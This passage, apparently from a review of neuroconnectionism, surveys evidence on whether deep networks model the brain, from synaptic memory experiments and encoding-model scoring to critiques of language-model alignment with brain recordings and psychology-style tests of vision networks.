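Researchers have, however, changed memories by changing synapses. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear light pulses delivered to the nerve fibres that carry sound to the amygdala, a region important for fear. Stimulation that weakens the fibres' synapses removed the fear, and stimulation that strengthens them brought it back. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues trained mice on a rotating rod, then used light to shrink the motor cortex synapses that had recently grown during practice, and the mice lost the skill. In flies, learning to avoid an odour weakens the output synapses of the mushroom body. When Minnick and colleagues weakened these synapses in their simulated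 flies, all the flies stopped approaching the odour. With the original settings, though, the flies stopped approaching it even if it had been absent during training. The change became specific to the odour only after the researchers cut another class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

In a 2015 experiment by Tomás Ryan and colleagues in Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, mice learned to fear a cage, and a drug then prevented the lasting strengthening of synapses. The mice no longer froze in the cage, but they did freeze when the researchers used light to activate the neurons that had been active during learning. So some trace of the memory had survived without the stronger synapses. Gallistel could argue that this trace was inside the cells. Ryan and colleagues thought it was the pattern of connections between the cells, which would still be a connectionist memory, but one that doesn't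 depend on the strengths of the connections.

Fear is a poor test because a fear memory could need only one number, which a synapse can store. A learned interval is a better test. Suppose we train some Purkinje cells on a delay of 150 milliseconds and others on 300, then return their input synapses to their pre-training strengths, which should abolish the learned pause in firing. We then strengthen all of those synapses by the same amount, which adds no information about time. If each cell pauses at its own interval again, the interval must have been stored somewhere other than in the synaptic strengths. If the cells no longer differ, the strengths probably stored it. Nobody can yet reset a cell's synapses this precisely without disturbing the rest of its chemistry, and a cell damaged by the procedure would look just like one whose memory had been in its synapses.

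## What it shows that networks predict brain recordings

Most comparisons of networks with monkey or human brains are based on activity rather than wiring. Researchers present the same pictures, sounds or sentences to a network and to an animal or person, and test how well the activity inside the network predicts the recorded activity. Deep networks predict it better than any earlier kind of model. Supporters of the neuroconnectionist programme count this among their best evidence, but critics argue that much of this success comes from how researchers calculate the scores.

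### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

The more common method is an *encoding model*, a mapping fitted to predict the recordings from the network's activity. The mapping is usually linear, so each neuron's predicted response is a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. Researchers build and score an encoding model in four steps.

1. Present the same stimuli to the network and the brain, and record the activity of each neuron and of each unit in one layer of the network.
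2. Set some stimuli aside as a test set. Use the others to find the weights that best turn the layer's activity into the response of one neuron.
3. Predict that neuron's responses to the test stimuli.
4. Correlate the predictions with the recordings, then repeat for the other neurons and layers.

Suppose a layer has only two units. One picture turns on only unit 1, and the neuron fires 2 spikes. Another turns on only unit 2, and the neuron fires 5. The weights are then 2 and 5, and the model predicts 7 spikes for a picture that turns on both. Real layers often have more units than there are stimuli, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, including its noise. Researchers usually deal with this by penalising large weights, a method called ridge regression.

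Even a perfect model would score below 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers therefore estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach, from how well repeated recordings agree. If two sets of recordings from a neuron have a correlation of 0.36, the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.60. A model with a correlation of 0.45 then reaches 0.45/0.60 = 75% of the ceiling. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the model explains 20% of all the variance, or 56% of the 36% that is explainable. A paper could report the same result as 75%, 56% or 20%, depending on which of these measures it uses.

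*Representational similarity analysis* compares which stimuli produce similar activity in a network and in a brain area, without fitting any weights. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are, usually as 1 minus their correlation. They do this for the network and for the brain area, then correlate the two lists of differences.

| Pair of pictures | Difference in the network | Difference in the brain area |
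|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the two lists is 0.95, so the systems largely agree about which things are similar. An encoding model can amplify a feature that is faint in the network, whereas similarity analysis uses the network's activity unchanged. Similarity analysis is therefore less flexible, but also more dependent on whatever dominates the activity. *Representation Biases* warns that networks represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they have learned both, and that this could bias comparisons with brains.

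### The founding results

Daniel Yamins and colleagues made encoding models of this kind prominent in vision research in 2014. They recorded from two areas of the macaque visual cortex while the monkeys looked at 5,760 images, and compared the responses with those of many convolutional networks. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to better predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, although nobody had trained them on neural data. The best network's top layer explained about half of the explainable variance in those responses. One of its middle layers best matched V4, an area that processes images earlier.

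Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that such results are significant. Neurons and network units both respond to images in highly nonlinear ways, so weighted sums of the units' responses would be very unlikely to match the neurons' responses if the two systems were unrelated. The order of the layers also tends to follow the order of the brain areas. They acknowledge that untrained networks often predict neurons well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

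In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned the comparison into a public ranking called Brain-Score. It combined how well networks predicted the responses of neurons in the same two areas with how closely they reproduced people's errors in recognising objects. Networks that recognised objects better tended to have higher Brain-Scores, but the relationship weakened among those that classified more than about 70% of images correctly on ImageNet, the standard test.

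Schrimpf and colleagues extended the approach to language in 2021, testing 43 models on three sets of recordings from people reading or listening. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word, did best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained transformers did surprisingly well. They took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design may be somewhat brain-like.

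### Models that learn from the recordings

In all these studies, researchers trained the network on a task and used brain recordings only to fit the final mapping. Some newer models learn much more from recordings. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex trained on their recordings of about 135,000 neurons in mice watching films. One part of the model is the same for all the mice, and a smaller part translates its output into the responses of each animal's neurons. For a new mouse, the researchers had to fit only the smaller part. The model also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it had not been trained on, such as noise patterns.

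According to The Transmitter, this works because many patterns of activity across a population of neurons are similar in different animals doing the same thing. Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, applies the same idea to people. It learns to use the internal activity of existing networks for video, sound and text to predict functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. Meta trained it on scans of more than 700 people, and it can also predict the responses of other people.

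Models trained directly on brain data are more accurate than the older ones, but their accuracy is weaker evidence about why brains work as they do. Yamins told Weiler that when a network trained on a task comes to resemble the brain, we have a theory that the brain is as it is because it was optimised for that task. Training directly on brain data, he said, means "going from a theoretical science to an empirical science". A model trained to match recordings would match them whatever made them the way they are. The argument that learning explains the brain's codes therefore still depends mainly on networks trained on tasks.

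### Very different networks score alike

If predicting brain recordings shows that a network works like the brain, networks that work differently should get different scores. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 vision models with fMRI recordings and found that, other things being equal, convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, as did networks trained with different objectives. The images a network was trained on made the largest consistent difference. They suggested that the standard methods for comparing networks with brains may be too flexible.

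Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, found much the same with 47 models and scans of ten people watching three-second video clips. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video without human labels, scored highest, but for most brain areas several other models scored too close to the best one to tell them apart. The leading group also included a model that learned to match pictures with captions and one that learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. This is a problem for the neuroconnectionist strategy of changing a network's architecture or objective to see which version fits best.

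Simulation can test whether such comparisons identify the right model. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, and used each model to generate artificial judgements. It then fitted all 20 models to the artificial data, for which the correct model was known. According to the paper, the best-fitting model isn't always the right one.

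Defenders can reply that the networks score alike because they have learned the same thing. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or independent features, from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* also notes that the structure networks share fits the visual cortex better than the structure specific to one model.

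This is good evidence that the agreement is real and that learning from natural images produces some of the brain's codes. But it gives little support to claims about the brain's particular wiring or objectives, because the shared dimensions appear whatever wiring and objective the modeller chooses. Höfling and colleagues suspect that moderate scores mostly reflect general-purpose features adapted to the statistics of natural scenes, which many systems would learn before they diverge in how they solve a task.

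### Word position, word rate and the language results

The language results of 2021 had a more basic problem. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same three datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*.

In one of the datasets, people read short passages one sentence at a time while in a scanner. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. The signal from the scanner changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. If the response to sentence 2 was 5.2 and the response to sentence 4 was 5.6, then 5.4 is a good guess for the response to sentence 3, regardless of its content.

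To measure the effect, the critics built a model that represented no information about language, only which moments were close together in the same passage, sentence or story. With random splits, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets. It accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first dataset, over 50% in the second and nearly 100% in the third.

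When Hadidi and colleagues kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set, the model without language scored zero, as it should. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher. Some of the 2021 conclusions no longer held. Transformers that predict the next word did not consistently beat recurrent networks or transformers that also see the words that follow. In the dataset of passages, GPT2-XL's best layers shifted from the early and late ones to the middle ones. In all three datasets, models that take context into account still beat models with one fixed code per word.

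Feghhi and colleagues also asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simple features could explain. For the two experiments with passages, the table gives the percentage of the variance explained by GPT2-XL that these features also explained.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The same, plus a fixed code for each word | 81% | 90% |
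| The same, plus word senses and sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Sentence length and position explained nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL could predict, so its predictions are not evidence that the transformer design is itself brain-like. In the second dataset, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what the trained model explained. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate (how many words arrive in a given time) could compete with trained language models on these datasets. GPT2-XL also explained only 3% to 4% of the total variance in scans of people reading new passages, before any correction for noise.

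The table shows that most of the match in these experiments doesn't require anything like grammar or next-word prediction. It doesn't show that the match is an artefact, because fixed codes for words identify which words are on the page, and a reader has to know that too.

In *Open reviews* (2025), a neuroscientist who has worked on many language encoding studies called a draft of the paper by Hadidi and colleagues "unequivocally correct" about the methodological missteps, but worried that it would lead readers to reject the whole research programme. A spot-check suggested that most published studies had kept their training and test data properly apart, and Hadidi and colleagues say in the final version that many did. The three datasets were also small, with ten, five and five participants, and most of the texts were unlike natural stories. Another group had found the link between next-word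 prediction and brain scores in fMRI recordings from 100 people and magnetic recordings from 95. Feghhi and colleagues accept that simple features might explain much less in datasets with many hours of recording per person.

Some newer work tests whether anything specific to language remains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the correlations survive a reduction in the number of dimensions and a change of similarity measure, and that they appear only for models trained on human language. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained language models to predict brain activity badly while still modelling the same text well. The altered models became worse at linguistic tasks, especially those involving meaning and syntax. If the overlap with the brain consisted only of word position and word rate, removing it should not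 have had this effect. However, both readers and language models have to identify words, and a model that lost some of that information would do worse at most tasks. So the result is better evidence that the overlap matters to the model than that the brain uses it in the same way.

We also can't check whether a language model's layers match brain regions in the right order, as we can in vision, where the areas form a known sequence. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that nobody knows the stages of language processing well enough to say what a correct match would look like.

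### Matching a brain as another brain does

A noise ceiling is the score that a perfect model of one individual's brain could reach. But individuals differ, so even another brain would not reach it. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose a formal test of the standard Cao and Yamins suggested, that a model should match a brain as closely as another brain does. If a second monkey's neurons predict the neuron in our example with a correlation of 0.50, the model's 0.45 is 75% of the noise ceiling but 90% of the brain-to-brain score.

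Some networks already come close to this standard. The best models reach about 90% of the brain-to-brain score on common benchmarks for the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the mouse visual cortex, and brain scans of people looking at natural images. They fall far short in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, and in one comparison they predicted a person's responses to sound clearly worse than another person's brain did.

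A model passes the formal test if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the model-to-brain distances and the brain-to-brain distances. With few animals, the statistical test may miss a real difference, so a model could pass because the study was small.

Researchers also have to decide what kind of mapping to allow. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) recommends the strictest one that still works between members of the same species. Matching units to neurons one-to-one is too strict, since even the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. In recordings from 31 mice, matching individual neurons did worst, a linear mapping did better, and a mapping that also allowed for the way neurons turn their input into firing did best. In human scans, which are much coarser, the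 linear mapping was as good as any.

Thobani and colleagues also insist on testing prediction in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. Suppose a network has 100 independent features of equal size and a brain area has ten of them. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, but the brain area predicts only 10% of the network's activity. In human scans, the candidate models barely differed in how well they predicted the brain, but networks trained so that neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons often do in the cortex, scored clearly better when the brain was used to predict the network.

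Several stricter tests followed in 2026. Höfling and colleagues reasoned that a good model of V1 should predict later visual areas less well than V1, and that its accuracy should fall in the same proportions as when another person's V1 is the predictor. These proportions were very consistent between people. The best networks had equalled or beaten the brain-to-brain score in almost every area on ordinary linear prediction. But all of them fell short of another brain on the pattern across areas, measured by similarity analysis, and the V-JEPA models did especially badly in most areas.

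In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of the brain's response a model predicts. Using scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 images repeatedly, they identified the dimensions of each visual area's response that recurred reliably. Predictions from other people's brains recovered about 96% of the leading dimension, and on average 87% of the top ten. In some cases a trained network and a random one predicted an area about equally well but recovered different dimensions, so an overall score would have hidden the difference. *Back to the Feature* raises a similar concern about language models and proposes examining which dimensions of their word representations account for the match with brain recordings.

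The harshest result concerns language. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, required a model to pass four tests:

- It had to beat simple baselines and severe controls, such as the model's own activity shifted in time.
- It had to reproduce the profile that other brains show.
- It had to lose accuracy in specific places when a candidate mechanism was removed.
- It had to approach the reliability of the recordings themselves.

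None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four tests. Weaker rules would have produced many successes, since 196 of 414 predictions beat the simple baselines before Jia applied the severe controls.

Jia checked whether brain recordings could pass the tests, because a language model's failure would tell us little if nothing could pass. In one dataset, profiles from repeated recordings passed the second and fourth tests on all nine measures, but in another, profiles from different people passed on none. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four tests. The tests can therefore detect a match, but Jia did not show that a real brain would pass all four. In the second dataset, it is unfair to expect a language model to pass when profiles from other people's brains did not.

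The claim about vision has held up best. For several visual areas, networks trained on images or video predict responses about as well as another individual's brain does, though current networks do not reproduce the finer relationships between areas. In language, the advantage of models that use context has held up under better controls, but the evidence for the claims about next-word prediction and the transformer architecture is weaker than it seemed in 2021.

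### Whether a hard task forces a brain-like solution

Yamins and Nayebi have proved versions of Cao and Yamins's argument that a hard task has few solutions. Their first theorem concerns two networks with similar layered designs that solve the same task. If the activity of one network is a linear function of the activity of the other in two successive layers, then every unit whose nonlinearity is used in the task must have a counterpart in the other network, up to a change of scale. For example, if the task cannot be solved with fewer than 80 such units and the layer has 100 units, at least 80% of the layer's units have counterparts. In a second set of theorems, they show that if two such networks match linearly at the last layer, their earlier layers match too.

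The theorems are about networks with almost no spare units. If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 1,000, the guarantee covers only 8% of the layer's units. Brains and large networks probably have a lot of spare capacity. The theorems also treat the brain as a second network of the same general type, which is part of what critics dispute.

Recent evidence is less favourable to the idea that networks become more like brains as they perform better. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported, from three experiments, that networks had become worse at predicting the inferior temporal cortex as they became more accurate on ImageNet. Maps of which parts of an image drove the neurons showed that the networks relied on different features, and this difference grew with accuracy. The 2014 result was so persuasive because it showed the opposite trend.

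Defenders can reply that ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of difficulty. Sorting photographs into categories is only part of vision, and a network trained on billions of images can get better at it with shortcuts that a monkey couldn't learn. Linsley and colleagues removed the trade-off by also training networks to rely on the parts of images that people rely on. That suggests the problem lies in the training and not in networks as such, though it also means that training on object recognition alone was not enough to produce the brain's solution.

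The dispute over grid cells raises the same question. In 2018 two groups trained recurrent networks to track their position from their own movements, and some units developed regularly spaced firing like that of grid cells. This seemed to explain why animals have grid cells. In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on tasks of this kind. Nearly all learned to track position, but only about 10% developed grid-like patterns. The patterns depended on details such as how the modeller coded the target positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued that modellers had chosen these details because they produced the patterns.

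Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their earlier theory predicts which choices lead to grid cells, and that the 11,000 networks behaved as predicted. This answers the charge that the grid patterns are an accident, but the task still has many solutions without them. Feather and colleagues report that the best models predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice and rats, where grid cells are found, almost as well as another animal's recordings do. Both findings can hold if the brain works under a constraint that most of the 11,000 networks lacked. One condition in Sorscher and colleagues' theory is that activity cannot be negative, which Whittington and Dorrell think is one of the two biological details that matter most.

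## How networks fare in controlled experiments from psychology

Very different networks predict brain recordings about equally well, so a high score is weak evidence that a network works as the brain does. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that high scores on ordinary photographs are weak evidence for the same reason. They want researchers to test networks as psychologists test people, by changing one feature of an image at a time and checking whether the network's responses change as people's do.

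Either the outline or the fur is enough to identify a cat in a photograph. Suppose people go by the outline and a network goes by the fur. They will agree on almost every photograph, however many we test, because things shaped like cats nearly always have fur. The network may also predict activity in the visual cortex, because its units for fur are active whenever the brain's neurons for cat shapes are. An image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin would reveal the difference, because people will say "cat" and the network will say "elephant".

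Marin Dujmović and colleagues showed that a network's similarity to real neural recordings can be misleading. They trained a network on images in which a small patch of pixels revealed the category, so the network did not need to process the objects at all. By choosing where to put the patches, they could make this network as similar to neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex as a network trained on ordinary photographs was.

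Brain-Score, the public ranking of networks, includes data from an experiment that altered images in 17 ways. But its overall score averages over these alterations, so it doesn't show which ones affect a network the way they affect people.

### Shape and texture

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. People mostly identified the object by its outline. A network trained on photographs classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant with 64% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

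Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar figures. Each category had its own shape and one other distinguishing feature, such as a segment of a particular colour. People sorted by shape and could not learn some of the other features at all. Networks relied on the other feature, even when the researchers had first trained a 50-layer network to prefer shape and then fixed the weights in 49 of its layers.

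Training can change a network's texture bias. *Shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. It averages 88% in children aged four to six. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 83% when its training images imitated the way children's vision develops. This training lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while a milder version reached 70% and slightly improved accuracy. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) found a similar shift after early training on line drawings. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still mostly followed texture, while networks that also had guidance from language moved markedly towards shape.

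It is less clear that the problem is a bias towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed one feature at a time instead of putting two in conflict, and measured how many images people and networks could still classify.

| Feature suppressed | People | ResNet-50, standard version | ResNet-50, state-of-the-art version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
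| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |

Both versions of the network depended most on local shape, so Geirhos's pictures may have revealed this dependence rather than a preference for texture as such. People also did worst without local shape, but they coped far better than the network did. The two versions have the same number of weights, so the improvement from one to the other presumably comes from better training.

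### Images that fool networks

Networks classify some generated patterns as everyday objects with over 99% confidence, even though the patterns look like nothing familiar to people. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that these patterns might be a network's equivalent of visual illusions. Bowers and colleagues reply that they are nothing like the illusions people experience. Networks trained on such images misclassify them somewhat less often, but people need no such training.

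*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested whether relying more on shape would close this gap. It altered images more and more while a convolutional network continued to classify them correctly. The network was still 100% accurate when the images' texture no longer resembled the original, though some of the edges survived. On these images, a transformer that relies more on shape kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its normal accuracy than a second convolutional network did, although the surviving edges should have given it an advantage. Correcting texture bias does not seem to fix this failure.

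### How the parts fit together

Recognising a shape also involves registering how its parts are arranged. In the 1990s John Hummel and B. J. Stankiewicz taught people to recognise simple figures made of lines, then showed them two kinds of altered figure. One kind had a single line moved from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse, which changed little of the image. The other had two lines moved, which changed more of the image but kept all the above-below relations the same. Across five experiments, people often mistook the figure with the same relations for the original, but rarely the one with a changed relation. Malhotra and colleagues found that networks confused both kinds with the original, even after explicit training on relations like these.

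Nicholas Baker and colleagues found a related difference with silhouettes. Networks had more trouble when the researchers made the outline jagged, which removes local detail, than when they rearranged the parts, while people showed the opposite pattern.

Recent models, including those that process both images and text, still have trouble with shapes. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that leading models failed tasks that young children find easy, such as choosing the piece that fits a gap in a pattern. It suggests that the models compress shapes into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curve of an edge. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) tests models on tasks such as finding which of six shapes differs from the others in how its parts are related, and attributes their difficulty to weak step-by-step visual processing.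 Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and newer ones may do better.

### Seeing groups and wholes

The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century studied how people see separate elements as wholes. For example, people can tell apart two pictures that each contain one dot in a different place. If we add the same extra dot to both pictures, people tell them apart faster, because each picture now contains a pair of dots and the pairs have different orientations. Valerio Biscione and Bowers found that networks, including those with high Brain-Scores, instead represented the pictures as *more* alike after such additions. The networks were somewhat sensitive to closure, the tendency to see an incomplete figure as complete, but only in their later layers, whereas in people the effects of closure appear early in visual processing.

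Training matters here too. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) examined transformers that had learned to fill in hidden parts of photographs. The transformers responded to the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. The effect disappeared when the discs were misaligned, as it does for people. The transformers also grouped nearby elements together.

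A larger comparison suggests that such successes do not make a network human-like in general. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on four tasks related to grouping. One task was to identify the objects in 80 black silhouettes, and the researchers compared the models' errors with those of ten people.

To do this, they used *error consistency*, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose a person and a model each identify 72% of the silhouettes. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 52% of the images and both wrong on about 8%, so they would agree on 60%. If they actually agree on 80%, which is halfway between 60% and 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

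Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.49. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were as consistent with people as people are with one another. All four were commercial models, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The median error consistency of the other 30 with people was 78% of the human level.

Two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images had the lowest consistency of all, even though that kind of training had produced the response to the Kanizsa triangle. But filled silhouettes have no gaps to complete, so they test closure indirectly at best.

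### Same or different

People can judge whether two shapes are the same without training, even if they have never seen the shapes before. Guillermo Puebla and Bowers reported in 2022 that convolutional networks could learn to do this for one kind of shape but often failed on others. Networks trained on irregular closed shapes, for instance, failed on pairs of arrows.

*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results from a transformer that had already learned to match photographs with captions. After further training to judge whether two squiggles were the same, it was right on average 97.8% of the time for three other kinds of object, including photographs of real things. When trained on the photographs instead, it scored only 50% on squiggles, the level expected from guessing. Photographs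 can be compared by colour or texture, and the network apparently learned to compare shapes only when it couldn't rely on those features.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, compared two ways of training the same networks on the same images. With standard training on ten kinds of shape, small convolutional networks mostly did no better than guessing, even on new examples of those ten kinds. The researchers then used meta-learning, the approach Lake and Baroni had used for new combinations of words. The network practised on a few examples of one kind of shape, and the training adjusted its starting weights so that this practice would help more. A network with six convolutional layers became almost perfect on the kinds it had trained on. The researchers also left each kind out of the training in turn and tested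 the network on it. The network scored about 95% or more on seven of the ten kinds, and did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled figures, though still better than guessing.

### What the modellers replied

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article by Bowers and colleagues together with commentaries. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins, Martin Schrimpf and others replied on behalf of Brain-Score. They objected that the critics had offered no better model, since a model of vision must accept images as input. They also thought that building a separate model for each illusion or laboratory effect would never produce a theory of vision, because such experiments use a tiny fraction of possible images. They proposed turning the critics' list of failures into new Brain-Score tests, and reported that some networks already matched people, within the noise in the human data, on a test of how the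 parts of a shape are arranged.

In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues said they had never recommended abandoning networks and that further work on them was one of the four approaches they had proposed. They also named rival models, including JIM, a network published by Hummel and Irving Biederman in 1992 that recognises line drawings from their parts and the relations between them. JIM accounts for people's sensitivity to those relations but cannot process photographs, an ability they consider "a perk, not a barrier to entry". They welcomed controlled experiments in Brain-Score, but only if the ranking shows how each manipulation affects a model instead of averaging all results into one accuracy figure. They are also building MindSet, a public set of such tests.

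JIM explains more than an ordinary network does about why moving one line matters, but it cannot predict how people will see an arbitrary scene. A network that can process any scene but confuses the two altered figures does not explain how people recognise shapes.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept the critics' evidence and think the problem is getting worse. Players of their online game, ClickMe, highlighted the parts of a picture that identify an object, covering about a quarter of the images in ImageNet. People identified a hare by its head, while one transformer relied on the grass around it. As networks have become more accurate on ImageNet, the parts of a picture they use have begun to look less like the parts people use, and their match with monkey neurons has declined too. Training on the ClickMe data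 improved the match with people, so Linsley and Serre blame the training data and objectives rather than the architecture.

Greater scale can also narrow the gap between networks and people. Bowers and colleagues themselves note that training on much larger sets of images has made networks' errors more like people's, though a substantial difference remains. Among the 45 models Athreya and Malladi studied, accuracy and error consistency had a weak positive correlation.

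Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed that some claims about networks as the "best models" of vision were exaggerated, and that networks still failed many psychological tests. But they called these failures "a snapshot in time". Earlier networks handled distorted images badly and preferred texture to shape, but by 2023 some no longer did, and they saw no evidence that the other failures were permanent. They added that no earlier model that takes in images passes many of these tests either. They wanted models both to predict and to explain, because "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted".

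### Wrong architecture or wrong training

When a network fails one of these tests, the cause could be its architecture, training data, objective or learning rule. The cleanest way to find out whether the architecture is responsible is to keep it fixed and change the training. Gupta and colleagues did this for same-different judgements, and the study of children's visual development did it for texture. In both cases the same architecture succeeded with different training, so the architecture had not prevented success. Showing that an architecture is at fault is harder, because an untried training method might still work. The best evidence of an architectural problem is that networks ignored the relations between parts even after training designed to teach those relations.

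A model can also fail a test because of the way it produces its answers. People can judge how steeply a surface slants from its texture, though with systematic biases. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that models combining vision and language fail at this, but that activity inside the vision components of four such models was strongly correlated with the geometry of the surfaces. The language components didn't express this information, so someone who tested only the answers would have wrongly concluded that the models could not perceive slant.

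These repeated failures and repairs raise the question of whether anything could refute the approach. Golan and colleagues, in another commentary, call neuroconnectionism a computational language that cannot itself be falsified, and Doerig and colleagues similarly use Lakatos's ideas to defend its core. Bowers and colleagues reply that nobody thinks one network's failure refutes all networks. They object that researchers overstate how similar networks are to people and avoid tests that a false claim would probably fail. They add that reviewers and editors often want a solution before accepting a paper that reports a failure.

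Controlled experiments have refuted the specific claim that a convolutional network trained only to classify photographs recognises objects as people do. They cannot refute the broader claim that some network, with some training, does so, but that claim predicts very little until someone specifies the network and the training.

The repairs also differ in how much they support the approach. Linsley and Serre trained networks to use the parts of images that people use, so the improved match is largely what they trained for. Meta-learning likewise rewards a network for generalising from one kind of shape to another. The training based on children's visual development is more impressive, because it imitates something that happens to people and produced a strong preference for shape without being built to reward it.

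## Experiments designed to make rival models disagree

An experimenter who changes one feature of an image at a time has to guess which feature matters. Some researchers instead use the rival models to search for stimuli on which the models' predictions differ, then test which prediction people or animals match.

### Why ordinary stimuli rarely separate good models

Suppose two networks each classify 99% of a set of 500 photographs correctly. They can give different answers only when at least one of them is wrong, so at most ten of the photographs can be used to judge which network is more like people.

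A more accurate network isn't necessarily more humanlike. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by detecting the type of camera used. Owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment, so the network would agree with people on most photographs without using the animals' appearance.

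Rival models are also hard to tell apart because some features go together in the world. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* that faces differing in three-dimensional shape usually differ in colour and texture too. A model that compares shapes and a model that compares surfaces will therefore make similar judgements about most pairs of faces.

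The same thing happens with language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. They compared the answers with the predictions of nine models, ranging from counts of two- and three-word sequences to GPT-2. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, no model predicted the answers significantly better than any other.

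### A 3 to one network and a 7 to another

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made images, which they called controversial stimuli, to distinguish between models of how people recognise handwritten digits.

1. Choose two networks, A and B, and two digits, such as 3 and 7. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Find how confident A is that the image contains a 3, how confident A is that it doesn't contain a 7, how confident B is that it contains a 7, and how confident B is that it doesn't contain a 3. The image's score is the lowest of these four numbers.
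3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeat until it stops rising.
4. If the score is at least 0.75, the image can go to people, who rate how likely it is that each digit is present.

For example, if A gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 7, while B gives it 0.8 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 3, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is the lowest, 0.8. An ordinary 3 scores close to zero because B recognises it too. A person can't agree with both networks about a controversial image, so their answer counts against at least one of them.

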